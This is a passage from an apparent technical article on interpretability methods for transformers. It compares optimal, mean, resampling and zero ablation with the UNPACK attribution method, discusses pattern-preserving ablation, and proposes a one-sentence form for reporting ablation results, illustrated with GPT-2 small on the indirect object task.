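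Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that hurts performance least, which makes the choice of replacement less arbitrary. Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of the input can do less damage, because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value. In practice, they start from the component's mean output and improve the constant by gradient descent. On the indirect object task, they compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from matched prompts that use other names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

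The best constant for measuring a conditional effect depends on which other components are intact. With B ablated, every constant for A gives the same loss, so none is best. A researcher should therefore choose the constant in the intact model and use it in both measurements. Otherwise the measurements may differ in the replacement value as well as in the set of ablated components.

### What attribution with fixed selection hides

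Some attribution methods ablate nothing, so they need no replacement values. UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, works from one normal run. It holds the attention weights and the neurons' activations, which Chen, Plaat and van Stein call the selection, at their values from that run. UNPACK starts with a component's direct contribution to the logit. It divides the credit for that contribution among the positions or neurons that supplied it, then among the earlier components that wrote their inputs, and so on back to the embeddings. At an attention head, it sends one third of the credit through each of the queries, keys and values.

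In the example, the method passes B's contribution of 6 back to A, the only component that wrote what B reads. In a run without B, the method has nothing to pass back and assigns A 0. It therefore has to start from the intact model, as ablation does.

On the indirect object task, the method recovered known connections well. When the researchers traced the name movers' queries, an inhibition head was typically the strongest attention head after the first layer. When they traced the keys, the strongest inhibition head typically ranked tenth. Both results agree with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by path patching.

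But a component's credit for the computation that took place differs from the effect of removing it, because removal can change the selection. In the earlier example of a head that attends to two positions, A's signal in the query raises what the head reads from 2 to 3.6, a change of 1.6. UNPACK assigns the query's writers a third of 3.6, or 1.2, regardless of the actual change. It also gives an inactive neuron no credit, so it misses a writer that keeps the neuron off. It misses backups too, because it doesn't recompute anything.

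Components that act as constants cause the opposite error. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components received high credit whether or not the prompt repeated a name, while many components in the known circuit dropped out of the traces when no name was repeated. Comparing matched prompts was the only way to separate the two groups, and not every task allows that comparison.

An ablation can also freeze part of the selection. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes pattern-preserving ablation, which records the attention weights in a normal run and reuses them after removing a head. The removal can then affect what later heads copy but not where they attend. In the example with two positions, A's effect would be 0 instead of 1.6. Full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results for the models in that study. The results should differ for GPT-2's inhibition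 heads, which affect the name movers mainly by changing the name movers' queries. Running both versions shows how much of a writer's effect depends on changes in attention.

### A form for stating results

An ablation result is easier to interpret if it fits one sentence:

*With [ablated set] already ablated, replacing the output of [component] with [replacement value] on [data] changes [output measure] from [number] to [number].*

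If nothing else has been ablated, the ablated set is "no other component". A second sentence should name anything held fixed during the run, such as attention weights or normalisation divisors. Here are the entries for the example and for one measurement by Vaidyanathan and colleagues:

| | Two-coordinate example | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A | Head 11.10 |
| Ablated set | None, then B | None, then inhibition head 8.6 |
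| Replacement value | Zero | Output on a matched prompt with three different names |
| Data | One input on which A writes 3 | 1,000 prompt pairs, indirect object task |
| Output measure | Logit | Correct name's logit minus the repeated name's |
| Change, nothing else ablated | −6 (from 7 to 1) | +0.83 |
| Change, with the ablated set removed | 0 (from 1 to 1) | +0.41 |

The starting and final values are worth reporting alongside the difference. If the output measure is a probability, for example, readers can use them to recalculate the effect in log-odds and check whether the interaction keeps its sign.
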